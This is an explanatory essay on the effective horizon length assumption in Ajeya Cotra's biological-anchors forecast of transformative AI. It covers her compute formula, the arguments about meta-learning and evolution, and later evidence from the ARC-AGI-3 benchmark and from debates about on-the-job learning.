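# The effective horizon length assumption in compute-based forecasts of transformative AI

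## How the biological-anchors forecast works

The biological-anchors forecast estimates when it will become affordable to train an AI system powerful enough to transform the world economy. Ajeya Cotra wrote the report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, in 2020 for Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organisation that funds work on the risks of advanced AI, among other causes. The report runs to more than 200 pages with its appendices and circulated as a draft. Cotra (2020) stressed that the work was unfinished and did not represent the organisation's official view.

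Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) wanted a date for transformative AI because a lot of its spending depended on the answer. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* that he saw at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years, but this was a judgement call. Interviewed in Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra said that a good case for arrival within ten to twenty years would justify spending more on AI risk, and on quite specific things, because funders could then guess which institutions would build the technology and perhaps even what kind of software they would use. If nothing looked plausible for thirty years, slow investments such as work with high-school students would become relatively more attractive.

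### What counts as transformative

Open Philanthropy defined "transformative" AI by comparison with the industrial revolution. Cotra made this comparison measurable by tying it to economic growth. The world economy currently doubles about every 25 years, and she counts AI as transformative if it makes growth about ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years. Other writers define the term differently; *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists several definitions, one of which requires AI to replace humans in at least half of economically useful work.

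This definition concerns only effects, so it leaves open whether one program does the work or thousands do, and it avoids arguments about whether a machine can have feelings. But Cotra conceded to Filan that it gives a forecaster no concrete system to base an estimate on. For the calculation she therefore used a narrower concept, a "transformative model", meaning a single trained system that would produce that acceleration if many copies of it went to work in today's economy. She pictured a virtual worker who can do what a person can do remotely, about as well and as cheaply. She thought such a worker would be sufficient for transformation and probably more than necessary.

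The forecast therefore estimates the cost of one route to transformative AI. A collection of specialised systems might achieve it sooner and for less money. The computing power might also become available before other requirements, such as suitable training data.

### How a model learns

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The computer produces an output by doing multiplications and additions with these parameters. Each such operation is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and researchers measure the total computation used in a training run in FLOP. The totals are so large that researchers write them as powers of ten, and a factor of ten is called an order of magnitude. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) instead measures how fast a computer works, or how much computation a model uses each second while it runs.

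Training begins with random parameters. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary of Cotra's report for lay readers, gives the example of a network that has to tell photographs of dogs from photographs of cats. The network guesses which animal a picture shows, and the training program compares the guess with the correct label. It then adjusts the parameters so that the right answer becomes more likely on similar pictures. The standard method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The computer takes a random batch of examples, calculates which way to move each parameter to reduce the error, moves them all a little that way, and goes on to the next batch. Batches can be very large; in the illustration Cotra gave Filan, training on 100 million examples takes only 1,000 successive steps, with 100,000 examples processed in parallel in each.

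A model learning to tell dogs from cats gets feedback on every guess, but in many tasks feedback is less frequent. In Cotra's example, a learner has to make coffee by walking to the kitchen, putting on a pot, waiting for it to boil and pouring a cup. If a teacher approves or corrects each move as it happens, the learning signal is dense. If the teacher only tastes the finished cup, the signal is sparse, and it is unclear which move caused a bad cup.

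Pretraining gives a language model a dense signal. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text, and since the text contains the right answer, every token yields a correction. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model acts, and the training program rewards it according to the outcome. The reward can come after every action, but often it comes only at the end. For example, a model may play a ten-minute game of StarCraft, a strategy video game, and receive a single reward based on whether it won.

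Developers can combine the two. Cotra sketched how one might automate customer-service calls by pretraining a model on internet text until it produces sensible English, training it further on transcripts of real calls, and then improving it by reinforcement learning, with customers' or supervisors' ratings as the reward.

The forecast also measures a model's experience in subjective seconds, because models can process text much faster than people and clock time is therefore a poor measure of how much experience a model has had. A subjective second is the amount of experience a person would have in one second. The research organisation Epoch AI quotes Cotra's example in its illustrated guide to the report. People read about three or four words a second, so a language model goes through one subjective second whenever it processes three or four words. A model that uses a thousand times as many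 FLOP/s as the brain, and also reads a thousand times as fast, uses the same amount of computation per subjective second as a human reader.

### Estimating the computation

The forecast consists of two calculations. One estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. The other projects when some developer could afford that much computation.

Cotra mentions earlier biological forecasts by Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil. From the 1990s, they compared the brain's computing power with the falling price of computers and expected human-level AI roughly when hardware as powerful as the brain became cheap, somewhere between 2010 and 2030. Cotra objects that even with a computer powerful enough to run a brain-like program, somebody still has to find the program. Machine learning searches for it through training, which can require enormously more computation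 than running the resulting program.

Cotra still started with the brain. She took her central estimate of its computing power, about 10^15 FLOP/s, from a study Joe Carlsmith did for Open Philanthropy, in which he consulted more than thirty experts. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses (the connections between nerve cells), each fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to between one and ten FLOP. The most common objection is that the brain's cells must do more computation than this. Carlsmith examined many possible sources of extra computation and found most of them implausible, though Cotra put a couple of orders of magnitude of uncertainty around the estimate.

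She then raised it tenfold to estimate the size of a transformative model. Human designs tend to be worse than nature's, often by a couple of orders of magnitude (she compares cameras with eyes), but a transformative model could work without doing everything a human brain does.

The brain offers more than one reference point for how much training a model of that size would need, because a person learns a great deal in one lifetime but starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped. Cotra set out six hypotheses, which she called anchors.

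- Under the lifetime anchor, training takes about as much computation as a human brain performs from birth to the age of 32 or so, with an upward adjustment because machines learn less efficiently than children.
- Under the short-horizon neural network anchor, developers train a model of roughly brain size on as many data points as past training runs would suggest, and each data point amounts to seconds or minutes of subjective experience.
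- Under the medium-horizon neural network anchor, the model and the number of data points are the same, but each data point amounts to hours or days.
- Under the long-horizon neural network anchor, each data point amounts to months or years.
- Under the genome anchor, the model uses a brain's worth of computation but has only about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes (750 million), and its data points again last for years.
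- Under the evolution anchor, training takes about as much computation as the nervous systems of all animals have performed since the first neurons.

Cotra assigned a probability to each anchor and reserved some for the possibility that none of them would be enough. The three neural network anchors together received most of the probability. The medium-horizon anchor received more than either the short- or long-horizon one, so her forecast did not depend on long horizons alone.

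She also reduced the probability of the lowest estimates of the computation required. The training run for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, had cost about $1 million. If that much computation were enough for a transformative model, some company would surely have trained one already. She therefore set the probability of any total below AlphaStar's to about zero. She also reduced the probability of totals up to 10,000 times larger, with smaller reductions for larger totals. She told Filan that the estimates still span about 22 orders of magnitude.

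### Projecting when someone could pay for it

The projection of affordability is much simpler and combines three trends, which the AI researcher Rohin Shah summarized beneath Cotra's post *Draft report on AI timelines*. It assumes that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. A study of image recognition had found a halving time of 16 months, but Cotra expected slower gains elsewhere because researchers compete directly to reduce the computation that task needs. The projection also assumes that the price of computation halves every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest single training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years.

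None of these trends continues for ever in the model. Spending, for example, is capped at 1% of the yearly output of the largest national economy, a ceiling Cotra based on what governments spent on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. While all three trends continue at these rates, the computation available to a developer, measured relative to 2020 algorithms, grows tenfold about every two and a half years. Each extra order of magnitude in the training estimate therefore delays the forecast date by roughly that long, and by more once spending reaches its ceiling.

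For each year, the model then gives the probability that someone could buy the computation required. That probability passes one half in the early 2050s. Strictly, this date is for when someone could afford the final training run. Cotra also used it as the date for transformative AI, because she thought the reasons for an earlier arrival (such as a cheaper route) and a later one (such as regulation or a shortage of data) roughly cancelled out around the middle of the range.

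### What AI looked like in mid-2020

Cotra dated her estimates July 2020, when OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was only weeks old. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later retrospective on the forecast, calls GPT-3 the most advanced AI of that year and puts its training compute at about 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI had trained it on 300 billion tokens, which Cotra converts to about 3,000 subjective years of reading. Karnofsky described it as a little smaller than a mouse brain, and earlier large models as closer to the size of a honeybee's. Language models could already complete lines of code for programmers, and Cotra thought them "a little bit useful" for routine work. But she judged GPT-3 much less useful than a human in virtually every job that consists of working with language.

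Some other very large training runs of the period used reinforcement learning on games. AlphaStar, also at about 10^23 FLOP, was the most expensive run of 2019 that Cotra knew of, and trained on 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft. OpenAI Five trained on 7,000 subjective years of Dota, a team battle game.

Extrapolating from these runs requires deciding which of them the training of a transformative model would resemble. If it resembled GPT-3's, a data point might be a single word. If the model had to learn from whole attempts at hard problems, a data point could be an hour spent on a university mathematics exercise before checking the answer, or something far longer. This quantity is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience a model must process, on average, before one can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. Epoch AI notes that, unlike most other quantities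 in the forecast, it cannot be read off existing trends. When Filan asked in 2021 which inputs were most important to get right, Cotra put the brain's FLOP/s first, because every anchor depends on it, and the effective horizon length second. In the report, she had called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and said she found every value from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible.

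## What the effective horizon length is and how it multiplies compute

The effective horizon length is the average amount of data, in subjective seconds, that a model has to process before one can tell, at a chosen level of confidence, whether a slight change to it (a "perturbation") made its performance better or worse. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, a post by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, quotes Cotra's definition in full.

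### From one word to one year

Next-word prediction has close to the shortest possible effective horizon. If a small change to the parameters makes the model give the right next token a higher probability, the change helped, at least on this example. The feedback arrives after a single token, or a fraction of a subjective second.

Now suppose that a model spends a subjective year on a research project, and its only feedback is an evaluation of the result. A small change to its parameters may lead it to choose a different experiment in the first week. The training signal can't show whether that choice was good until the project is evaluated, so the model needs the whole year to produce one piece of evidence. At human reading speed, a year of experience is about a hundred million words, and a next-word predictor would get feedback on each one.

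Most training problems lie between these two. In Epoch AI's example, a model reads a sentence and answers true or false, and the horizon might be the length of the sentence. For the customer-service model of the previous section, a cautious estimate would be the length of a phone call, a few minutes. Cotra expected the horizon to be much shorter, because a lot of what the model has to learn is how to produce sensible English, and it gets feedback on that at nearly every token. A supervisor can also often judge a reply before the call ends.

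The effective horizon length is an average over everything the model has to learn, so a small share of long data points can account for most of it. If 99 out of 100 data points last one second and the other lasts a year, the average is nearly four days.

Besides delay, Cotra lists several other things that can lengthen the horizon: sparse feedback, noisy or biased proxies for success, actions whose consequences depend on chance, and rare but very important kinds of input. A driving model, for example, might go through many hours of ordinary traffic before it met the one situation where a change to the model had made it worse. Cotra expected reinforcement learning to generally have longer horizons than next-word prediction, with a lot of variation within each.

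Her estimates handle noise differently from delay, however. Suppose a small change raises a StarCraft model's chance of winning from 50% to 51%. Each game has a clear result, but detecting the improvement with reasonable confidence would take roughly ten thousand games. Read literally, the definition counts all those games as part of the horizon. But developers can average out noise by using larger batches and processing the examples in parallel, and Cotra told Filan she was willing to estimate how much data this would take by extrapolating from existing training runs. She had more specific views about how long a model must act before any feedback arrives, so she gave this delay its own factor. In practice, the horizon in her calculation mostly represents this delay.

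### The formula

Cotra estimates the computation needed for training as

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

Here F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, and P is the number of parameters. K and α are constants that describe how much more data a larger model needs. K × P^α is the number of data points the model must train on, each one horizon long. F × H is the compute needed for each data point, so multiplying F × H by K × P^α gives the total compute.

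F is about 10^16 for the neural network anchors, ten times Cotra's central estimate for the brain, and she used it to estimate P, the number of parameters. In typical networks, each parameter accounts for 1 to 100 FLOP in a forward pass, which is one run of the network from input to output. She thought that a model working at human speed would need 0.1 to 10 forward passes a second. The brain's synapses fire roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second, people read about four words a second, and fighter pilots can react in about a tenth of a second, which would require ten passes a second. Each parameter would then account for 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP a second, so a model with an F of 10^16 would have 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. Researchers have reason to aim for the lower part of this range because models with fewer parameters need less data. Cotra centred her distribution on about 3 × 10^14, more than a thousand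 times as many parameters as GPT-3 had.

The exponent α is less certain. Many theoretical results imply that the data required grows in proportion to the number of parameters, which would make α equal to 1. Measurements on language models had suggested lower values, and Cotra took 0.8 as her median. With that value, doubling the number of parameters increases the data points required by about 74%.

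As a worked example, with K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, she estimates the cost of training a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. People need hours to learn a game well, so she sets the horizon at one subjective hour, or 3,600 seconds. The model is between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3 billion parameters, and uses 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. (The printed calculation uses 10^11 as the parameter count, but her result is correct for 3 billion.) Training takes about 6.5 × 10^10 data points and a total of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which costs $200 million at the price she assumes. With a horizon of one second, the same model would cost about $60,000 to train.

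The same constants give a rough figure for a transformative model. With 3 × 10^14 parameters, P^α is about 3.8 × 10^11, and multiplying by 1,700 gives 6.5 × 10^14 data points. At 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, training then costs about 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP for every second of horizon:

- about 2 × 10^32 FLOP for a horizon of 32 seconds
- about 2 × 10^35 FLOP for a horizon of 8.8 hours
- about 2 × 10^38 FLOP for a horizon of one year

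Even with the 32-second horizon, the model would train on about 650 million subjective years of experience, compared with AlphaStar's 400,000. With the one-year horizon, it would train on 650 trillion. Many copies would gather this experience in parallel, but each would have to finish its year before anyone could judge the result. Cotra therefore expected a long-horizon run to need thousands of forward passes a second, so that a subjective year would take hours of real time.

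F covers only the model's own computation. If the model learns by acting in a simulated world, running the simulation also takes compute. Cotra thought it likely, though not certain, that the model would account for most of the total. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts this for the neural network anchors, because they assume training environments similar to today's, but questions it for the evolution anchor.

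H is a multiplier in the formula. Cotra reasoned that if it takes twice as much data to judge each change, the whole training run should need twice as much data. When a reader of the draft asked why the relationship should be linear, she agreed this was an important uncertainty. She said it had implicitly led her to give more weight to short horizons and to the possibility that no anchor would be high enough. She did expect the rule to hold in clean artificial cases. For example, if a programmer inserts a blank frame between every two frames of an Atari game, the model must process twice as many frames to learn the same things.

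But the blank frames only make the game longer, while a year-long project also contains many more decisions than a one-minute task. It may be harder to work out which of those decisions led to the final result, and that could make the compute required grow faster than the horizon. It could also grow more slowly, if much of what the model needs to learn has nothing to do with the length of the project. Reinforcement-learning experiments later tested the proportional rule directly.

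### Three ranges of horizon

Cotra divided the plausible values of H into three ranges, each spanning three orders of magnitude, with boundaries she calls somewhat arbitrary. The bottom of the short range is close to the shortest horizons in current machine learning. The top of the long range, about 32 years, is longer than a person in our ancestors' environment would have needed to grow up and have children.

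She used a log-uniform distribution within each range, which makes every order of magnitude equally likely. A horizon between 1 and 10 seconds is as likely as one between 10 and 100 seconds, and the median for the range from 1 to 1,000 seconds is 32 seconds rather than 500. The table compares the point calculation above with the medians from her report and lists the probability she gave each anchor.

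| Range | Horizon (subjective seconds) | Midpoint | Point calculation (FLOP) | Cotra's median (FLOP) | Her probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 to 1,000 | 32 seconds | 2 × 10^32 | 10^31 | 20% |
| Medium | 1,000 to 10^6 | 8.8 hours | 2 × 10^35 | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long | 10^6 to 10^9 | 1 year | 2 × 10^38 | 10^38 | 15% |

The table departs from the report's text in one place. Cotra writes that the long range begins at 8.8 hours, which looks like a slip, since that is the midpoint of the medium range. A log-uniform range from 8.8 hours to 32 years would have its midpoint at about two months, not the one year she gives. The table uses a lower end of 10^6 seconds (about twelve days), which produces the one-year midpoint and gives all three ranges the equal width she describes.

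Her medians are lower than the point figures because she drew F, P, K and α from probability distributions, rather than fixing each at a single value, and multiplied the draws. The median of the results can differ from the figure obtained by multiplying the individual medians. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a lay account of the forecast, simplifies the calculation to H × 10^30 FLOP. That matches the medium-horizon median almost exactly, but it gives about three times the short-horizon median and about a third of the long-horizon one.

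Cotra's medians also rise faster than the horizons. From the short anchor to the long one, the midpoint of H grows a million-fold, while the median grows ten-million-fold. The formula alone can't produce the extra factor of ten, because its result is proportional to H. In Epoch AI's guide, the short and long distributions are centred at about 10^32 and 10^37 FLOP, an increase of only a hundred-thousand-fold. It seems best to treat all these medians as accurate to an order of magnitude at most. With any of these figures, the choice of horizon changes the estimate far more than a few-fold correction to the brain's computing power would.

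The genome anchor has its own horizon range, from about 1 to 32 subjective years, averaging about 5. Cotra assumes here that the model must acquire some ability that evolution selected for, such as learning efficiently, and that a data point lasts about as long as a generation. According to Epoch AI, the genome anchor has no short or medium version because a training process structured like evolution gets only sparse feedback on each candidate genome.

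Despite the long horizon, Cotra's median for the genome anchor is only 3 × 10^33 FLOP, below the median for the medium-horizon neural network. It is lower because P is 750 million parameters instead of 3 × 10^14, so the formula gives about 2 × 10^10 data points, roughly 30,000 times fewer. A long horizon therefore requires an extreme amount of compute only if the model also needs a very large number of data points.

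### Combining the ranges

Cotra's overall distribution is a weighted average of the distributions for the separate anchors. The economist David Roodman objected to this in an April 2020 review of a draft. In the summary reproduced in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, he argues that all the anchors estimate the same quantity and that averaging them throws away the information that they ought to agree. The Bayesian way to combine several uncertain measurements of the same thing is to multiply their distributions and rescale the result. If two of them barely overlap, the combined estimate can fall between them, at the value that is least unlikely given both. Roodman wanted Cotra to look for the least implausible way to reconcile the frameworks, not necessarily to apply this procedure mechanically.

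Readers of the post replied that the anchors aren't measurements of that kind. Cotra assigns separate probabilities to the first affordable transformative model being short-horizon and to its being long-horizon, and it can't be both. I think this reply must be right about the horizon ranges.

The short range of H ends at 1,000 seconds and the long range begins at 1 million, so multiplying the two distributions would give zero everywhere.

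Roodman proposes modeling two levels of training at once. The inner level is the training of a single network, or the learning an animal does as it matures. The outer level is the search for a good design, which AI researchers carry out for networks and evolution carried out for animals. Each step of the outer search requires a whole inner training run, which contains a huge number of small parameter updates. Feedback on a design therefore takes a full training run or lifetime to arrive, even if feedback on each update within it is quick, so the same process can have a long horizon at the outer level and a short one at the inner level.

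### Other quantities with the same name

Writers on AI also use "horizon" for three other quantities, and it is easy to confuse them with Cotra's multiplier.

Episode length is the time one attempt at a task takes. Cotra puts a typical game of Dota at about 20 minutes. The effective horizon can be much shorter than the episode if useful feedback arrives along the way, as in the customer-service call. It can also be shorter if the model acts only at the beginning. For example, a model might choose an investment and then wait ten simulated years for the return. Cotra expected that running the environment for those years would take much less compute than running the model, and the model would have processed very little data.

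The discount horizon is a setting in a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Programmers usually make later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, once for every step of delay. The weights on all future rewards add up to 1/(1 − γ), which researchers use as the distance the algorithm looks ahead. With γ = 0.99, this distance is 100 steps. The reinforcement-learning experiments use the discount horizon as the task horizon. OpenAI's Dota model played well with a discount horizon of only about 2 minutes, a tenth of Cotra's figure for a whole game.

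As a first approximation, Cotra defines one data point as a stretch of experience as long as the discount horizon, or one whole episode if that is shorter. Astral Codex Ten likewise explains her "horizon" as the time it takes to learn how much reward an action earned. But changing the discount factor γ, which sets the discount horizon, doesn't by itself change how much evidence the model needs to learn the task. If rewards are rare, a full discount horizon may contain no feedback.

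METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the time horizon of finished models. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes with a stated success rate. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) discusses estimates for success rates of 50% and 80%. The time horizon measures how capable a model is, whereas a long effective horizon means that a model takes a lot of compute to train. AI Futures Project, which uses METR's measure in its forecasts, notes that its definition differs from Cotra's and owes more to work by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. A model trained almost entirely on short-horizon problems could still have a long time horizon if the skills it learned carry over to longer tasks.

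## Why long horizons seemed necessary: evolution and learning to learn

Cotra took horizons of months or years seriously because she thought a transformative model might have to learn new things as efficiently as people do. Plenty of useful work doesn't require this. She guessed that short-horizon training with techniques close to those of 2020 could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of the economically valuable work people do. But a single model that transformed the economy on its own would keep running into situations its training data didn't cover. Her argument from there has five steps:

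1. A transformative model must learn new skills and concepts about as efficiently as a person.
2. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) learns far less efficiently than people do, and researchers probably can't write an algorithm by hand that closes the gap.
3. Developers will therefore have to use SGD to find a model that has its own, better way of learning. This is meta-learning, or learning to learn.
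4. Natural selection gave people their ability to learn quickly, over a period when a generation typically lasted months or years.
5. It may therefore take months or years of subjective experience to tell which of two similar models is the better learner.

Cotra called the conclusion a "naive" default and thought the true horizon could be much shorter. She gave the long range only 15% of the weight.

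### Whether the model has to learn like a person

Cotra derived this requirement from her definition of transformative AI. She saw two ways one model could speed up growth tenfold. It could take over a wide range of jobs almost at once, in which case it would have to replace nearly any worker and learn on the job as they do. Or it could speed up research by much more than ten times, so that another powerful technology followed within a couple of years. A model like that would have to master difficult fields with very little help, because human researchers couldn't keep up with it.

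The requirement is most convincing for research, since nobody can train a model on discoveries that nobody has made. It is less convincing for ordinary jobs, because a developer can pay once for even a thousand times the practice a human trainee needs and then copy the trained model into every workplace. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, replying to an essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), counts this among several ways AI systems could become very capable while remaining inefficient learners. He thinks AI systems will probably automate AI research completely before they match the best people at learning on the job. If he is right, a model could set off very fast progress without meeting Cotra's first condition.

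### How inefficient gradient descent is

Professional Dota and StarCraft players reach their level after a few years of training, whereas OpenAI Five needed about 7,000 subjective years and AlphaStar 400,000. GPT-3 read for 3,000 subjective years and saw far more text on almost any topic than any person has, but it still couldn't replace people in most language work.

Cotra suggested that people learn faster than stochastic gradient descent (SGD) because they can reason about what a piece of information means. Someone who loses a strategy game may realise that they sent out their scouts too late, and change only that. SGD applies the same rule to every data point. Researchers had used it for decades without making it dramatically more efficient, so she doubted that anyone would soon design a learning rule as good as a person's.

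However, these comparisons exaggerate the difference between the two learning processes. A person comes to their first game of Dota already able to see, steer a mouse and recognise an enemy. OpenAI Five started from random parameters, so some of its 7,000 years went to learning things the human player already knew. A fairer comparison would take a model with broad training and count only the experience it needs to learn the new game. SGD may still do badly on that comparison, but developers could also improve the result by giving the model a better starting point, which weakens the case for meta-learning as the only solution.

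### What evolution says about the horizon

Cotra cites animals as evidence that evolution selected for learning. Bees, mice, crows and octopuses can all learn tricks that their ancestors never needed. People spend months training dogs to guide the blind, herd sheep or find bombs. She infers that, over hundreds of millions of generations, natural selection shaped the brain's architecture, its mechanisms of attention and motivation, and the way its connections change with experience, so that animals would learn effectively.

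The horizon depends on the length of a generation, not the number of generations, because Cotra's formula bases the number of data points on the number of parameters. She also says she isn't claiming that training would take as much computation as evolution did, which is the assumption behind the separate and less likely evolution anchor.

The argument is weakest where it infers the time needed to judge a model from the length of a generation. Natural selection acts on learning only through survival and reproduction, so a mutation that helps a young mouse learn gets its full test only over the mouse's life, even if a laboratory could detect the improvement in an afternoon. Developers can test learning directly, as the laboratory does, by giving two models the same unfamiliar game and comparing their scores after an hour.

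Generation length would still be a useful guide if short tests failed to predict long-term learning. A change might help a model learn a game in an hour without helping it master a research field over a year. In that case, developers would need some tests that lasted a year. Cotra at first leaned toward the view that such skills would need a significant share of the training data, perhaps 1% or 10%, which would be enough to account for most of the training compute, but she became very uncertain after discussing it with others. She also thought that other abilities evolution had selected for might have horizons of months or more, though meta-learning seemed to her the most likely source of a long horizon.

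### What a long-horizon training run could look like

In Cotra's main sketch of such a run, a model trains through self-play. Developers would place several copies of the model in rich simulated worlds, where the copies would have to compete and cooperate to collect reward over episodes lasting several subjective years. Reinforcement learning, an evolutionary method or both would then adjust the model to collect more reward over a whole episode.

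The design imitates an account of how human intelligence evolved. People who were slightly cleverer than their neighbours could gain allies by being persuasive or useful, and could more easily deceive or defeat their enemies. This put pressure on everyone else to become cleverer. As a very small-scale example, Cotra cites an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of simulated agents played many games of hide-and-seek and developed strategies and counter-strategies that nobody had explicitly taught them.

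Without competition, a model could instead spend a few subjective years trying to prove a theorem or write a novel before a person judges the result. Developers could also use the same kinds of problems as in short-horizon training, such as writing code or controlling robots, but give feedback much less often. In every version, the model would have to run far faster than real time, so people could take part in only a tiny fraction of its experience.

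### The cost of learning to learn a video game

By 2020, meta-learning had achieved little. Cotra knew of no strong demonstration of a model learning something that would take a person several minutes to learn. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, but as far as she could tell, a person would understand these tasks from the description alone and finish them in under a minute. A possible explanation, based on her argument, was that the models had been too small and their horizons too short.

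She checked whether this was plausible with the video-game calculation from the previous section, which has a one-hour horizon and comes to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or $200 million. She again based the model's size on animals, choosing one between a bee and a mouse because there is solid evidence that mice learn complex behaviours and more ambiguous evidence for smaller animals. She expected a mouse-sized model to learn better than a mouse, because developers would train it specifically to learn, whereas evolution had selected the mouse for survival and reproduction.

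The dollar figure assumes a model with 3 billion parameters and a price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which she considered optimistic for 2020. With the 10^11 parameters in her printed formula, the run would need about 4 × 10^26 FLOP and cost almost $4 billion.

Even the smaller model would play for about 7 million subjective years. Cotra was not surprised that nobody had spent $200 million on a model that learns video games. The lack of a demonstration was therefore weak evidence against meta-learning, and equally weak evidence that long horizons were what was missing.

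### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which produces tests of AI reasoning, released a benchmark that resembles Cotra's problem. The benchmark, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), is a collection of turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can use a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work out both by trying things. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and required each game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set.

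Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them solved completely the first time they played. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes. The scoring rewards fast learning. On each level, the foundation divides a typical successful player's number of moves by the model's and squares the result, so a model that needs ten times as many moves as that player scores 1%. Later levels count more than early ones.

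The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the foundation's April revision. In September, GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's flagship model, scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness. A harness is the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long sessions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels with the second harness at its highest reasoning setting. The foundation found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to need much more exploration than people, even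 on games the models could solve.

The 62.7% is the figure that is comparable with other models' Standard results. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although the 7.8% came from the Standard harness.

Models can now learn, within a session, an unfamiliar game that takes people several minutes, which Cotra hadn't seen a model do in 2020. But this tests her estimate only loosely. The games are shorter than the one she had in mind, and with a horizon of 8.1 minutes instead of an hour, her formula would give about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or some $30 million. Astra is also a general-purpose model, whereas she was estimating the cost of training a small model only to learn games. Greenblatt expected in mid-2025 that training runs would soon reach 10^27 FLOP, roughly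 forty times her estimate for the one-hour problem. A success with that much computation can't show whether her estimate of $200 million was too high or too low.

It's also unclear from the scores what kind of training produced the ability. If developers had trained a model on many similar games and rewarded it at the end of each, its success would be an example of meta-learning with a horizon of minutes. If the ability came mostly from predicting text, it would be evidence that such training isn't necessary. The foundation keeps most of its games private and deliberately made them unlike the public ones, partly because it believes that models had trained on material resembling its two earlier tests. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on one of those earlier tests, the model's reasoning used the test's own numbering of the colours, which the prompt hadn't mentioned.

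The low scores in March are also hard to interpret because they depend so much on the harness. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one built by Duke University researchers, but on another game it scored 0% both ways. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by retaining its reasoning and compressing long sessions (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

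Finally, the benchmark counts only moves, and a model can think for any length of time between them. Astra needed little experience to learn the games, but its Standard run cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or roughly $475 a game. The foundation paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### Learning in a session and learning on the job

GPT-3's ability to pick up tasks from its prompt, known as in-context learning, directly challenges the idea that meta-learning needs long horizons. The model uses earlier text to respond better to what comes next, without any change to its parameters. It acquired this ability through next-word prediction, which has almost the shortest possible horizon.

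Next-word prediction could plausibly produce this ability to learn from text. Suppose a document introduces an invented word in its first paragraph and keeps using it. A model that works out the meaning will predict the later sentences better, and the training program corrects it at every token. A small improvement in its ability to learn can therefore lead to better predictions within a page. But this training rewards learning only within the text the model can take in at once. For GPT-3 that was 2,048 tokens, or several minutes of reading, which fits Cotra's observation that its new skills were all brief ones. The disagreement is therefore about whether the ability extends to learning that takes a person weeks or months.

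Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, argued in June 2025 that language models do not learn on the job as people do. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get them to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. They did these jobs passably but never got better, whereas his human editors had improved by noticing many small things about what he and his audience liked. He compared working with a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and writing instructions for the next student.

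Patel agreed that models learn within a session. If he rewrote a few bad paragraphs of an essay, the model would start making good suggestions for the next ones, but what it had learned was lost when the session ended. Saving a written summary helped only partly. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would sometimes undo an improvement he had worked out with it because the summary left out the reason for the change. He thought less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped at that point. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar work.

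Patel's experience supports Cotra's view that a general worker has to be able to learn. It is weaker evidence about training horizons, because the models he used had fixed parameters and kept nothing between sessions except what somebody wrote down for them. A model trained on year-long episodes would have the same trouble if its memory were erased after each session.

Greenblatt replied that reinforcement learning could work much as human learning does. People on the job mostly notice that something went well or badly, sometimes because a colleague tells them, and adjust. An AI system could update its parameters in the same way. In 2025 such systems judged their own work less reliably than people did and learned less from each attempt, but Greenblatt saw both as differences of degree that were already shrinking. He thought simple fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) with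 a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems. He thought something else was holding models back in most other work. In software engineering, for instance, they couldn't yet match a person given three hours, usually because they were confused or bad at acting independently.

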